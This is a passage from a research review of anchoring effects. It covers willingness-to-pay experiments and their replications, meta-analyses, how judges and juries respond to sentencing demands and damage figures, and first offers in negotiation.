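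Each student had a chance of buying one of the products, based on their answers. A random device decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count. If the maximum counted, the experimenters used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which they draw a price at random and the person buys at that price if it is below their maximum. Students therefore did best by stating their true maximum. Suppose a keyboard is worth $40 to someone. If they write $30 and the random price is $35, they miss a good deal. If they write $50 and the random price is $45, they pay $5 too much.

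The digits still had a significant effect on the price of every product:

| Product | Average maximum, lowest fifth of numbers | Average maximum, highest fifth | Correlation with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
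| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

Each fifth of the class contained only 11 students, so the averages are imprecise. For a correlation of 0.42 in a group of 55, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.62. The six results are also not independent, since the same students priced all the products.

Although the prices depended on the digits, they were consistent with each other. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness". They propose that people start with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the average wine. A student whose digits are 25 could then answer the first question either way. If she says yes, she commits to valuing the average wine at $25 or more, so she has to price the rare wine higher. Her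 later prices are consistent with each other because she bases them all on that first answer.

### What is at stake for economics

A demand curve shows how much of a product people would buy at each price. Economists usually assume that it reflects stable preferences, meaning that people will pay more for a keyboard if they expect to get more out of it. If so, people's purchases are evidence of what makes them better off.

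An orderly demand curve is weak evidence for the assumption. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that demand would fall as prices rose even if consumers picked at random from what they could afford. The MIT students' answers would have produced a normal-looking demand curve for keyboards, but the curve would probably have been higher if the same students had had higher social security numbers.

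The problem is most serious where there is no market price. Governments sometimes use surveys to estimate how much people value a public good, such as clean water. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all the polluted lakes in the province. Respondents who see both options tend to distinguish between them much better. Coherent arbitrariness would explain this, because people can compare two quantities even if they have no fixed idea of what either is worth.

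### Getting paid to hear a noise

A student might not know how much they would enjoy a book or a wine, so Ariely and colleagues ran further experiments with something participants could sample first. They played 132 people at MIT 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some participants considered whether they would hear it again if paid 10 cents, some considered 50 cents, and a control group considered no price. All then stated the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and the payments were real.

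The average asking price was about 60 cents after the high anchor, 40 cents after the low one and 44 cents with no anchor. Only the high-anchor price differed significantly from the no-anchor price. The gap between the two anchor groups did not close over nine rounds, even though people heard the sound again whenever they were paid the random price to listen. High-anchor participants earned an average of $1.53, against $2.16 in the low-anchor group, because their asking prices were above the random price in more rounds.

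Participants might have taken the experimenters' 10 or 50 cents as a hint about a fair price, so the next experiment used the first three digits of each student's own social security number as the anchor. For example, 678 became $6.78. The 90 students priced sounds lasting up to ten minutes. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the others asked for $3.55. The digits made no significant difference to how the students later ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus. The anchor apparently changed the price they put on the noise but not how unpleasant they found it, as scale distortion theory would predict.

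Another experiment tested whether people treat anchors as information. Forty-four students priced three different sounds after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents, either in that order or in reverse. For the last sound, those who began with 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although the second group had just considered 90 cents. If people treated the anchors simply as information, the order shouldn't have mattered once they had seen all three.

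Economists often expect markets to correct individual mistakes, so Ariely and colleagues also had 53 students bid against each other in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders in each round heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Bids within each group grew more alike, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not converge. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups. However, everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, while real markets bring together people who have seen different numbers and whose errors might cancel out.

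### Four attempts to repeat the findings

Bergman and colleagues repeated the six-product experiment in Sweden in 2010 with 116 undergraduates. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that the Swedish study, like the original, used digits from identity numbers, and that it found a significant effect for five of the six products. For the design book, participants with the highest fifth of numbers gave prices 2.7 times those given by participants with the lowest fifth, slightly more than the 2.3 times in the original.

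Two years later, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis reported a very different result in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. In their buying experiment, 78 undergraduates generated random numbers on a computer, and the numbers had no significant effect on what they offered for any of six products. For the four products most similar to the original ones, people with the highest numbers offered slightly less than people with the lowest. The researchers also ran experiments with selling tasks and with lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, lists four results from the article, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.06.

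Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and questioned whether the original finding was robust. Li and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.13 in this replication and 0.42 in the original. The replication compared only about 75 people, and its confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.35, so it suggests a smaller effect than the original but does not show that there is no effect.

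Maniadis and colleagues also explain why a surprising first result deserves caution. The chance that it is true depends on how plausible the idea was beforehand and on the experiment's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect:

chance that a significant result is true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + significance level × (1 − prior))

Suppose that one idea in ten is true and that researchers use the standard significance level of 5 per cent. If an experiment has a power of 80 per cent, a significant result has a 64 per cent chance of being true. With a power of 30 per cent, the chance is only 40 per cent. If two independent experiments, each with a power of 80 per cent, both give a significant result, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. By this reasoning, the Swedish result makes it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke, although the original could still have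 overstated the effect's size.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) ran the strictest test of a random anchor in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*. They gave each of 316 people in Amsterdam a bottle of wine worth €6 or €7.50. Each person rolled a ten-sided die twice, normally with an experimenter watching, to get a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell the wine for that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept.

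People whose rolls were above the median asked for €6.07 on average and the others asked for €5.79, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each extra euro in the anchor raised the asking price by about 2 cents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. If the true correlation between anchor and asking price were 0.2, an experiment of this size would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The buying experiment of Fudenberg and colleagues would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that size for any one product.

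Ioannidis and colleagues had planned to test whether trading would reduce anchoring. Their participants bought and sold the wine in groups of two or eight, with everybody's offers visible, and then priced it again. Prices within each group became more alike, especially in the larger groups, but there was no anchoring effect for trading to reduce.

### Why do the results disagree?

Itamar Simonson and Aimee Drolet argued in 2004 that anchors influence buyers more than sellers, because sellers may think about the market price while buyers have to ask themselves how much they want the product. They found evidence for this, but in 2013 Robert Sugden and colleagues found stronger anchoring among sellers. The difference between buying and selling cannot explain the whole pattern, because the participants who sold their time to hear a scream showed strong anchoring, and the 78 people in the unsuccessful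 replication with six products were buyers.

The source of the number might matter more. The two experiments that worked best used identity numbers, and two that failed used numbers generated by a computer or a die. People might see a social security number as meaningful because it belongs to them, or because it is not entirely random. A person's place and date of birth can help to predict it. Either reason might make the number harder to dismiss, even though it is irrelevant to the price of chocolates.

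Yoon and colleagues tested this suggestion. They asked 116 students to price six products after considering either the last two digits of their social security number or a number they had drawn from a pack of 100 cards. They recruited some participants in class and others by email, because the original experiment had been a class exercise. The anchors significantly affected the prices of five of the six products. An extra dollar in the anchor raised the average price by 19 cents, and neither the source of the number nor the method of recruitment made a significant difference.

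The cards clearly had an effect, estimated at 21 cents per dollar, so a number does not have to be an identity number to anchor a price. The comparison between cards and social security numbers is imprecise, and one could have a moderately stronger effect than the other.

Anchoring may also occur in some experiments partly because participants mistakenly think the number is meant to guide them, but this does not consistently explain the effect. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments with social security numbers, people who called the number informative did not consistently show stronger anchoring than the rest.

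A class exercise might encourage such beliefs by giving the odd first question a purpose. The MIT students expected to learn how to estimate demand, whereas people in a laboratory know they are in an experiment and may be suspicious. To test this, Yoon and colleagues told one class that it was learning to measure demand and another that it was taking part in an experiment. The 82 students anchored about equally under both descriptions.

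Repetition might also have caused the effect, since participants usually copied the same number next to every product. In a third experiment, 194 people drew a new card for each product, and an extra dollar in the anchor still raised prices by 26 cents. Asking some of them to recall what they had previously paid for similar things made no significant difference. Familiarity with a product may therefore protect people from anchoring less than one would expect.

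Yoon and colleagues found most support for an explanation based on the range of the anchors. If hardly anyone would pay even $25 for a box of chocolates, then $25 and $75 are both high prices and may have much the same effect. Yoon and colleagues measured how far apart the two sums fell in the distribution of people's answers. In their first experiment, $25 was at the 91st percentile for the chocolates and $75 at the 99th, a gap of 8 percentile points. For the keyboard, the gap was 67 points. Across the experiments they pooled, anchoring was stronger when the gap was wider, and Fudenberg and colleagues' experiments had the narrowest gaps on average.

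However, strong anchoring may account for part of this relationship by widening the gap. The percentiles come from prices that people gave after seeing the anchors, and strong anchoring spreads those prices out. Yoon and colleagues also concluded that the gap explained only a small part of the disagreement. The gap would not explain the Amsterdam result, where the anchors ran from €0 to €9.90 and the average asking price was about €6.

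Chance explains some of the differences between such small experiments, but Yoon and colleagues found that their results differed too much from those of Fudenberg and colleagues for chance alone to explain. Nobody has yet identified what makes the effect appear in one laboratory and not in another.

### What 53 studies show together

The meta-analysis by Li and colleagues covers 53 studies from 24 articles, in which people stated a price for anything from wine to environmental protection. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.267, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.194 to 0.338, so the anchor accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in prices. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports an average effect for anchoring in general equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38, which would account for about 15 per cent of the variation.

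| Kind of study | Studies | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchor | 23 | 0.205 | 0.136 to 0.272 |
| Anchor given without explanation | 20 | 0.275 | 0.101 to 0.433 |
| Anchor related to the product | 10 | 0.415 | 0.328 to 0.495 |
| Buying | 36 | 0.273 | 0.180 to 0.360 |
| Selling | 17 | 0.251 | 0.144 to 0.352 |
| No real transactions | 31 | 0.307 | 0.200 to 0.407 |
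| Some chance of a real transaction | 14 | 0.240 | 0.136 to 0.338 |
| At least one real decision for everyone | 8 | 0.163 | 0.040 to 0.281 |

The type of anchor makes the clearest difference. Anchors related to the product, such as a price that somebody else supposedly paid, correlate about twice as strongly with what people will pay as random anchors do. The difference remained when Li and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. Product-related anchors can carry real information about quality or the going rate, so part of their larger effect may be reasonable. The correlation for random anchors, 0.205, is therefore the better measure of bias.

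Buying and selling produced similar average correlations. When Li and colleagues took other features into account, anchoring was somewhat weaker for selling, but the difference was not consistently significant. The correlations also fall as the decisions become more real, but this pattern disappeared in the same analysis. The group with the most real decisions has only eight studies, too few to establish whether real money reduces the effect. Experiments with paying customers are a better test.

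One study noticeably raises the average. In 1998, Green and colleagues asked the public about paying for public goods, such as saving 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. Li and colleagues put the correlation in that study at about 0.86, and the overall average falls to 0.241 when the study is left out. Respondents might well take the sum in the question as an estimate of what the programme would cost. If so, a strong response to it is not clearly a mistake.

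### The raw-data gap

Li and colleagues obtained the original data for 24 of the 53 studies and calculated the correlations themselves. The average correlation was 0.126 in these studies and 0.351 in the other 29, where they had to work from published figures. A correlation of 0.126 means that the anchor accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in prices.

The gap has several possible explanations. Researchers may choose to publish the analysis that shows the strongest effect, and converting their statistics into correlations can introduce further error. Researchers with fragile results may be less willing to share their data. The age of the studies may also matter, because early studies reported larger effects and their data may be harder to obtain.

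The choice of studies explains part of the gap. Maniadis, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had also co-written the articles behind five of the 24 results with raw data, and those five results average close to zero. The seabird study is among those without raw data. Leaving out all six still gives simple averages of about 0.18 for results with raw data and 0.34 for those without.

Li and colleagues tentatively conclude that publication bias is not a major problem in their analysis. They add that some small studies with weak effects may have gone unpublished, which would make their overall estimate too high. The raw-data gap is another reason to suspect the true average is below 0.267.

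### Can both verdicts be right?

Two meta-analyses found the same average correlation, 0.27, but reached different conclusions. Yoon and colleagues, whose meta-analysis was smaller, concluded that the anchoring effect was robust. Li and colleagues concluded that it might be less strong and robust than researchers had believed.

The two teams disagree mainly about what to compare this figure with. Yoon and colleagues asked whether the effect exists at all, after a replication had found none. Li and colleagues compared the figure with the much larger effects in early studies. An average of 0.27 is well above zero but well below the 0.52 that Ariely and colleagues found for the keyboard.

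The matching figures are partly a coincidence, because the teams pooled different evidence. Yoon and colleagues included only experiments in which people said what they would pay for consumer products after seeing a random number. Half of these were their own, and one was the original experiment. Li and colleagues found a lower figure, 0.205, for random anchors in general. Neither average includes the 316 people in Amsterdam, whose results would reduce both.

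Yoon and colleagues are right that the effect extends beyond one classroom, and even a modest correlation can mean a substantial difference in price. In their pooled data, each extra dollar in the anchor went with about 23 cents more in the price, so people whose numbers were 20 and 80 would differ by about $14 on average. The Amsterdam experiment nearly rules out an effect that large for its wine sellers.

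The average therefore doesn't predict well what the next experiment will find. Without the seabird study, the variation Li and colleagues found between studies implies that about 95 per cent of true correlations lie between −0.06 and 0.50. That range includes products and settings where an arbitrary number has no effect on what people will pay, and others where the effect is about as large as it was for the students at MIT.

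## How strongly do courts follow the numbers they are given?

Judges and mock jurors tend to give longer prison sentences and larger awards after seeing a higher number, sometimes even when the law requires them to ignore it. In experiments the effect is medium to large, although publication bias has probably inflated the estimates. The size of the effect in real trials is much less certain.

The law often gives courts only a wide range to choose from, which should leave room for anchoring. German courts, for example, can impose anything from one to 15 years for manslaughter. For pain and suffering the law often gives no figure at all, and New York's highest court has called the idea that money can compensate for an injury a "legal fiction". Two things should work against anchoring in court: the decisions matter a great deal, and many of the people who make them have spent years learning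 to set irrelevant information aside.

Even experienced judges seem to have no fixed way of converting the seriousness of a crime into a number. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) asked 131 American judges to sentence the same man for stabbing another customer to death in a bar. Judges who answered in years gave an average of 9.7 years, while those who answered in months gave an average of 66 months, or 5.5 years. Neither group saw an anchor. Some judges may have taken the unit as a hint, since some American jurisdictions use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones, but Rachlinski and colleagues doubt that this could explain so large a gap.

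Most experiments with judges use invented cases like this one, in which nobody goes to prison or pays damages. Such experiments can test whether legal training protects people from anchoring, but not whether high stakes do.

### Sentencing with loaded dice

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported the best-known courtroom experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In three of them, German legal professionals read a criminal case, considered a sentence from an irrelevant source, and then chose their own.

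In the first study, which used a rape case, a journalist phoned during a break and asked some participants whether the sentence would be above or below one year, and others whether it would be above or below three years.

The second case concerned a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, with a note that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, the average sentence was about four months after the lower demand and longer after the higher one.

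Participants might doubt that the number was random, so in the third experiment junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice. The experimenters had loaded the dice to give either three or nine, and each lawyer wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Englich reports in her review *Blind or Biased?* (2006) that 79 per cent of the lawyers called the number irrelevant to their decision. Those who had rolled nine still gave longer sentences than those who had rolled three.

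In a 2021 meta-analysis, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, calculated an effect size for each experiment:

| Source of the number | Participants | Anchors | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question | 42 | 1 or 3 years | 0.83 |
| A demand labelled as random | 39 | 3 or 9 months | 0.71 |
| The participant's own dice | 52 | 3 or 9 months | 0.80 |

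The three effects are similar in size, but the experiments were small, and each confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 1.4 or 1.5. Pooling all 133 participants gives a d of about 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.14.

No other team appears to have published a close replication of the dice experiment. The closest is a 2015 study by Andreas Glöckner and Englich, which compared relevant with irrelevant sentencing demands. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite it as evidence that irrelevant demands had no effect. But for one of the study's experiments, Bystranowski and colleagues calculated a d of 0.74 for the irrelevant demands and 1.49 for the relevant ones. Each figure is based on only 44 people, so the study is better evidence that the two kinds of demand differ in their effect than that irrelevant demands have none.

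Rachlinski and colleagues raise another doubt. Rolling dice before passing sentence is so odd that participants may not have taken the task seriously. (They also describe the participants as judges, a common mistake in accounts of the experiment.)

The procedure may also have strengthened the effect, because participants had to say whether the demand was too low, too high or just right. A real judge does not have to consider an irrelevant number. In another of Englich's experiments, a spectator in the courtroom shouted either "Give him five years" or "Set him free". Imhoff and Nickolaus report that the effect disappeared when participants did not have to evaluate the spectator's suggestion. Incidental numbers outside court likewise have little effect unless people have to think about them.

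### Do absurd demands backfire?

In civil cases the anchor is usually the sum that the plaintiff asks for, which lawyers call the ad damnum. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein tested its effect in 1996 by giving students the same description of a personal injury case with different demands. The students acted as jurors and decided how much compensation the plaintiff should receive. The blog post *Why do people always sue for ludicrous amounts of money?* (2012) reproduces these results:

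| Demand | Average award | Award as a share of the demand |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $990 | 990% |
| $20,000 | $36,000 | 180% |
| $5 million | $440,000 | 8.8% |
| $1 billion | $490,000 | 0.05% |

The demand for a billion dollars was 200 times as large as the demand for five million, but the award was only 11 per cent larger. Even that difference may be due to chance, since Bystranowski and colleagues list only 11 to 14 participants for each comparison.

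Many lawyers believe in a boomerang effect, in which an outrageous demand makes the plaintiff look greedy and reduces the award. Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler found some evidence for this in 2000, when they gave mock jurors demands of $1.5 million, $15 million and $25 million for pain and suffering. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, the middle demand produced the highest awards. A billion-dollar demand did not offend jurors in a different case, perhaps because how outrageous a demand seems depends on the injury.

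The pooled evidence suggests that raising an anchor brings diminishing returns. Bystranowski and colleagues divided anchors into low, medium and high, and found the largest average effects for medium ones, although the differences were not statistically significant. In comparisons between two anchors, d was 1.00 for medium anchors and 0.77 for high ones. People still moved towards the high anchors on average, so a very high demand seems more likely to add little benefit than to hurt the party making it.

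A plaintiff also has to win the case. Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, describe the fear that an outlandish demand will cost the plaintiff so much credibility that the jury finds for the defendant. What matters to the plaintiff is:

expected award = chance of winning × average award after a win

A plaintiff gains nothing from a higher demand if it raises the average award by half but reduces the chance of winning from 60 to 40 per cent. Experiments in which the defendant has already accepted responsibility cannot detect such a fall in the chance of winning. In Chapman and Bornstein's research, though, a higher demand made mock jurors more inclined to believe that the defendant had caused the injury, contrary to the credibility argument.

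### What judges do with numbers they should ignore

Rachlinski and colleagues have tested hundreds of judges at training conferences. In one of their earlier experiments, federal magistrate judges set damages for a person badly injured by a delivery truck. Half of the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, which was plainly without merit. This half then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the judges who had not seen the motion.

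In another experiment, some of the judges learned what the plaintiff had demanded in settlement talks, which the rules of evidence required them to disregard. Compared with judges who heard no figure, those told that the plaintiff would have accepted $175,000 awarded less, and those told that the plaintiff wanted at least $10 million awarded more.

In one experiment, administrative law judges considered the case of a secretary whose supervisor had insulted her with racial epithets and then fired her for complaining. In every version of the case, she mentioned a television court show on which someone in a similar position had won damages. The judges' median award was $6,250 when she gave no amount and $50,000 when she said the person had won $415,300.

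Legal limits on damages can act as anchors too. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) describes an experiment in which Rachlinski and colleagues reminded half of a group of Canadian judges that their country caps damages for pain and suffering at $300,000. The judges who got the reminder awarded more (d = 0.46). They presumably knew about the cap already, so they should have learned little about the case from the reminder.

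A cap prevents awards above the limit, but it may also increase awards that would have been far below it. Across five comparisons with a control group, Bystranowski and colleagues found an average d of 0.99 for caps, with a very wide confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.87. Legislators who introduce a cap to save defendants money could therefore increase what some of them pay.

### Twenty-nine studies together

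The meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues covers 93 effect sizes from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. It separates comparisons with a control group from comparisons between a high and a low anchor, which produce larger effects because the two anchors shift judgments in opposite directions.

| | Anchor against no anchor | High against low anchor |
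|---|---|---|
| Number of effects | 56 | 37 |
| Average d | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 95% interval | 0.44 to 0.73 | 0.69 to 1.12 |
| Average d after correction for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| People with legal training | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Lay people | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Possibly relevant anchors | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchors | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The uncorrected average of 0.91 for courts is close to the 0.825 for anchoring in general. The trim-and-fill correction assumes that 14 weak results are missing from each column. This may be too severe, because the unpublished results that the researchers obtained were not clearly weaker than the published ones. In the first column, they were somewhat stronger (0.73 against 0.54). The corrected figures are a cautious estimate, but they are still substantial.

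Legal training makes little difference in the table. Trained people anchored slightly less in both columns, but chance could easily explain the gaps, and trained and untrained participants often judged different cases. Townson (2019), in *The Anchoring Effect*, pooled 34 results from legal settings and found an average correlation of 0.36, equivalent to a d of about 0.77. In that analysis, expertise was associated with stronger anchoring. Because the two meta-analyses disagree about the direction of the effect, they give no good reason to think that training makes judges less or more prone to anchoring.

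Direct tests of whether experience reduces anchoring have been too small to answer the question. For a 2001 article, Englich and Mussweiler recruited 19 trial judges who had been in the job for about nine months on average, according to InThinking, a teaching website. The anchoring effect was d = 1.58. In another experiment in the same article, it was 0.92 among 16 professionals with about 15 years' experience, but with so few people the difference means little. Englich says that experienced judges in this line of research differed from junior lawyers only in feeling much more certain of their equally biased sentences.

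The results for relevance are also hard to interpret. Only two effects in the second column came from relevant anchors, so the low figure of 0.65 is unreliable. More importantly, Bystranowski and colleagues counted a number as irrelevant if the law forbade judges to use it. A plaintiff's demand in settlement talks is inadmissible, but it may still reveal how strong the plaintiff thinks the case is. So the averages for irrelevant anchors show that judges and jurors respond to numbers they should not use, but some of those numbers may have been informative.

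### Is a demand partly evidence?

The same problem affects most research on anchoring in court. Badly injured people usually ask for more compensation than slightly injured people, and a prosecutor knows both the case and the usual sentences. A judge who is unsure what sentence a crime deserves therefore has some reason to move towards the prosecutor's figure, though she should allow for the prosecutor's wish to win.

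Rachlinski and colleagues accept this point about their own earlier experiments. Judges might have taken the motion to dismiss as a sign that the defendant thought the case was worth very little, and the award on television as a sign that the secretary's treatment was more serious than it sounded. Of the experiments on judges that they review, they regard only the one with dice as free of this problem.

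Some evidence suggests that the information jurors take from a demand does not fully explain its effect on awards. In Chapman and Bornstein's research, larger demands increased awards without changing how severe the mock jurors thought the injury was. If the jurors had treated the demand as a clue about the injury, their view of its severity should have changed too. But they could still have treated it as a clue about the going rate for such injuries, which laypeople are unlikely to know.

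In another experiment, Englich and Mussweiler attributed the sentencing demand to a first-year computer science student. The demand still strongly influenced experienced judges, although the student's opinion should have carried no legal authority. Together with the results for random demands, this makes it likely that judges give numbers more weight than they deserve. Nobody knows how much of the response to an ordinary demand is excessive, because nobody has worked out how much it should influence a sensible judge.

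### Prosecution against defence

Most experiments present a single demand, but a judge in a criminal trial usually hears two. In *Blind or Biased?*, Englich argued that defendants in Germany are at a disadvantage because the prosecution makes its closing speech first. If the first number has the strongest effect, letting the defence speak first would help defendants.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this in a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students. The students read a file on a man who had found his partner kissing somebody else in a bar and killed the other man by hitting him over the head with a bottle. The file included police, medical and witness reports, the relevant laws and both closing speeches. The researchers varied the two demands and their order, and did not ask the students to compare the demands with anything. All figures in the table are in months:

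| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89 | 88 |
| 153 | 75 | 103 | 103 |
| 153 | 27 | 85 | 86 |

Adding four years to the prosecution's demand lengthened the sentence by about 14 months, and taking four years off the defence's demand shortened it by about 17 months. The order of the demands made no detectable difference. It probably gives neither side an average advantage of more than about five months, at least when people can reread both demands, as these students could. Judges can do much the same, because they take notes.

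Speaking first could still help the prosecution by raising the defence's own recommendation. Englich cites experiments in which defence lawyers recommended longer sentences after hearing a high demand from the prosecutor. Imhoff and Nickolaus fixed both demands in advance, so their experiment could not measure this effect. In their data, each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's demand added about 0.37. If defence lawyers added a third of a month to their own demand for each extra month the prosecution requested, the total effect of that extra month would rise from 0.29 to about 0.41 months.

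Sentences also varied more when the demands were far apart. The two demands averaged 90 months in both the first and last rows of the table, but the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 to 21 months in the first row and 28 to 31 in the last. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. The same pattern would appear if every student considered both demands but the weights differed from student to student. In either case, extreme demands make the outcome depend more on which judge hears the case.

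Defendants in civil cases face a harder choice, because naming a low figure may sound like admitting responsibility. The evidence on whether a low figure helps them is mixed. In comparisons with a control group, Bystranowski and colleagues found that the main anchor had less effect when a second number opposed it (0.40, compared with 0.63 without one). In comparisons between high and low anchors, the effect was larger with an opposing number (1.18, compared with 0.84), though that difference could be due to chance.

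### What happens in real cases?

Court records show that judges' decisions closely follow the numbers they receive. In one American study, judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in more than 80 per cent of cases. In Taiwan, judges who set compensation for the unlawful use of land rely heavily on the rates the two sides suggest. Englich and others found that sentences in European court files follow the prosecution's requests.

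None of this proves that the numbers influenced the decisions. Prosecutors demand more for worse crimes, so demands and sentences would rise together even if judges never listened to prosecutors. Probation officers and judges may agree because they have read the same file. Researchers can adjust for the details in a case's records, but not for everything the people in the courtroom saw and heard.

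Shari Diamond and colleagues watched recordings of real juries at work. Their 2011 study drew on 31 civil cases, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Anchoring Bias in Jury Trials*. The plaintiff's demand influenced awards, but the jurors seemed to receive it less favourably than mock jurors usually do. The researchers concluded that the dangers of bias from lawyers' figures "appear to be overstated" for real juries. That is plausible, because jurors who discuss a case can challenge a number that someone filling in a questionnaire alone might accept. However, 31 cases are too few to measure the effect precisely.

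The most informative records come from Maryland, where judges receive a recommended sentence calculated on a form. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl studied cases in which an error on the form made the recommendation too high or too low. These errors have little to do with how serious the crime was, so they are almost as useful as an experiment. The wrong recommendations still influenced the sentences. This need not be a bias, because a judge who trusts the form has good reason to follow it. But it is strong evidence that the number itself can change the sentence a real defendant receives.

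## How much does the first offer shape a negotiation?

An ambitious first offer usually gets the person who makes it a better price if the two sides reach a deal. It also makes a deal less likely, because the other side can walk away from an offer it finds outrageous. It is much less certain that simply going first is an advantage.

### The sale of a factory

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reported three experiments in which business students negotiated in pairs. In one, the pairs bargained over the price of a factory, and the experimenters told either the buyer or the seller to make the first offer. The average price was $24.8 million when sellers went first and $19.7 million when buyers did.

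Galinsky and Mussweiler also tested a defence by having some of the students who received the first offer think about the other side's alternatives to a deal, its reservation price (the worst price it would accept) or their own target price. The table gives effect sizes for the advantage of going first, with and without these thoughts, from *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025). The first row is for counteroffers and the others are for final prices.

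| What the second mover thought about | Advantage of going first (g) | Advantage in the comparison group (g) |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's alternatives | 0.28 | 1.25 |
| The other side's reservation price | 0.48 | 1.47 |
| Their own target | 0.28 | 1.09 |

Galinsky and Mussweiler concluded that these thoughts eliminated the advantage. The thoughts probably reduced it, but with only 16 to 20 negotiations in each condition, the margin of error is about one standard deviation either way, so a modest advantage may well have remained.

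Later experiments found the same effect in Thailand. In Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win*, Galinsky says that going first also helped negotiators who had little power.

### An early average

Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, pooled 19 results from 16 articles. The average correlation between the anchor, usually a first offer, and the final outcome was 0.497. They took this to mean that each extra dollar in the first offer goes with about fifty cents more in the final price, but a correlation cannot show that by itself:

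change in price per extra dollar = r × (standard deviation of final prices ÷ standard deviation of first offers)

If first offers vary twice as widely as final prices, a correlation of 0.5 means 25 cents per dollar.

Orr and Guthrie also reported a correlation of only 0.37 among experienced negotiators. However, they list only two studies of experienced negotiators, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.39, and any average of those figures must be at least 0.39. Their analysis therefore gives little reason to think that experience protects negotiators from anchoring.

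### Going first and aiming high

The meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues is much larger, with 374 effects from 90 studies and 16,334 participants. It separates five questions. In the table, positive numbers are good for the person making the first offer. The last column shows the range where about 80 per cent of the true effects should lie.

| Result | Effects | Average g | 95% interval | 80% of true effects |
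|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better terms from going first | 80 | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.65 | −0.32 to 1.16 |
| Link between size of first offer and terms | 53 | 1.56 | 1.19 to 1.92 | 0.29 to 2.83 |
| Better terms from an ambitious offer | 187 | 1.14 | 0.73 to 1.55 | −0.12 to 2.40 |
| Deals reached after an ambitious offer | 13 | −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 | −0.83 to −0.01 |
| Other side's satisfaction | 41 | −0.40 | −0.53 to −0.26 | −0.64 to −0.17 |

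The average effect of 0.42 for going first means that a randomly chosen first mover would get better terms than a randomly chosen second mover about 62 times in 100. The wide range in the last column includes negotiations where going first is a disadvantage.

The link between the size of the first offer and the final terms is equivalent to a correlation of 0.62. The negotiators chose their own first offers, so this link does not prove that the offers caused the outcomes. For example, a stubborn seller may both open high and refuse to come down.

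The 1.14 figure is better evidence of cause and effect, because experimenters decided who received an ambitious offer and who received a moderate one. But its size depends on how far apart they set the offers. Petrowsky and colleagues found that each extra percentage point between the two offers added about 0.045 to g, so an offer 10 per cent higher than another would produce an effect of about 0.45. One experiment compared first offers of $350,200 and $150,200 and produced a g of 17.09. Many of these studies also stopped at the counteroffer and used it in place of the final price.

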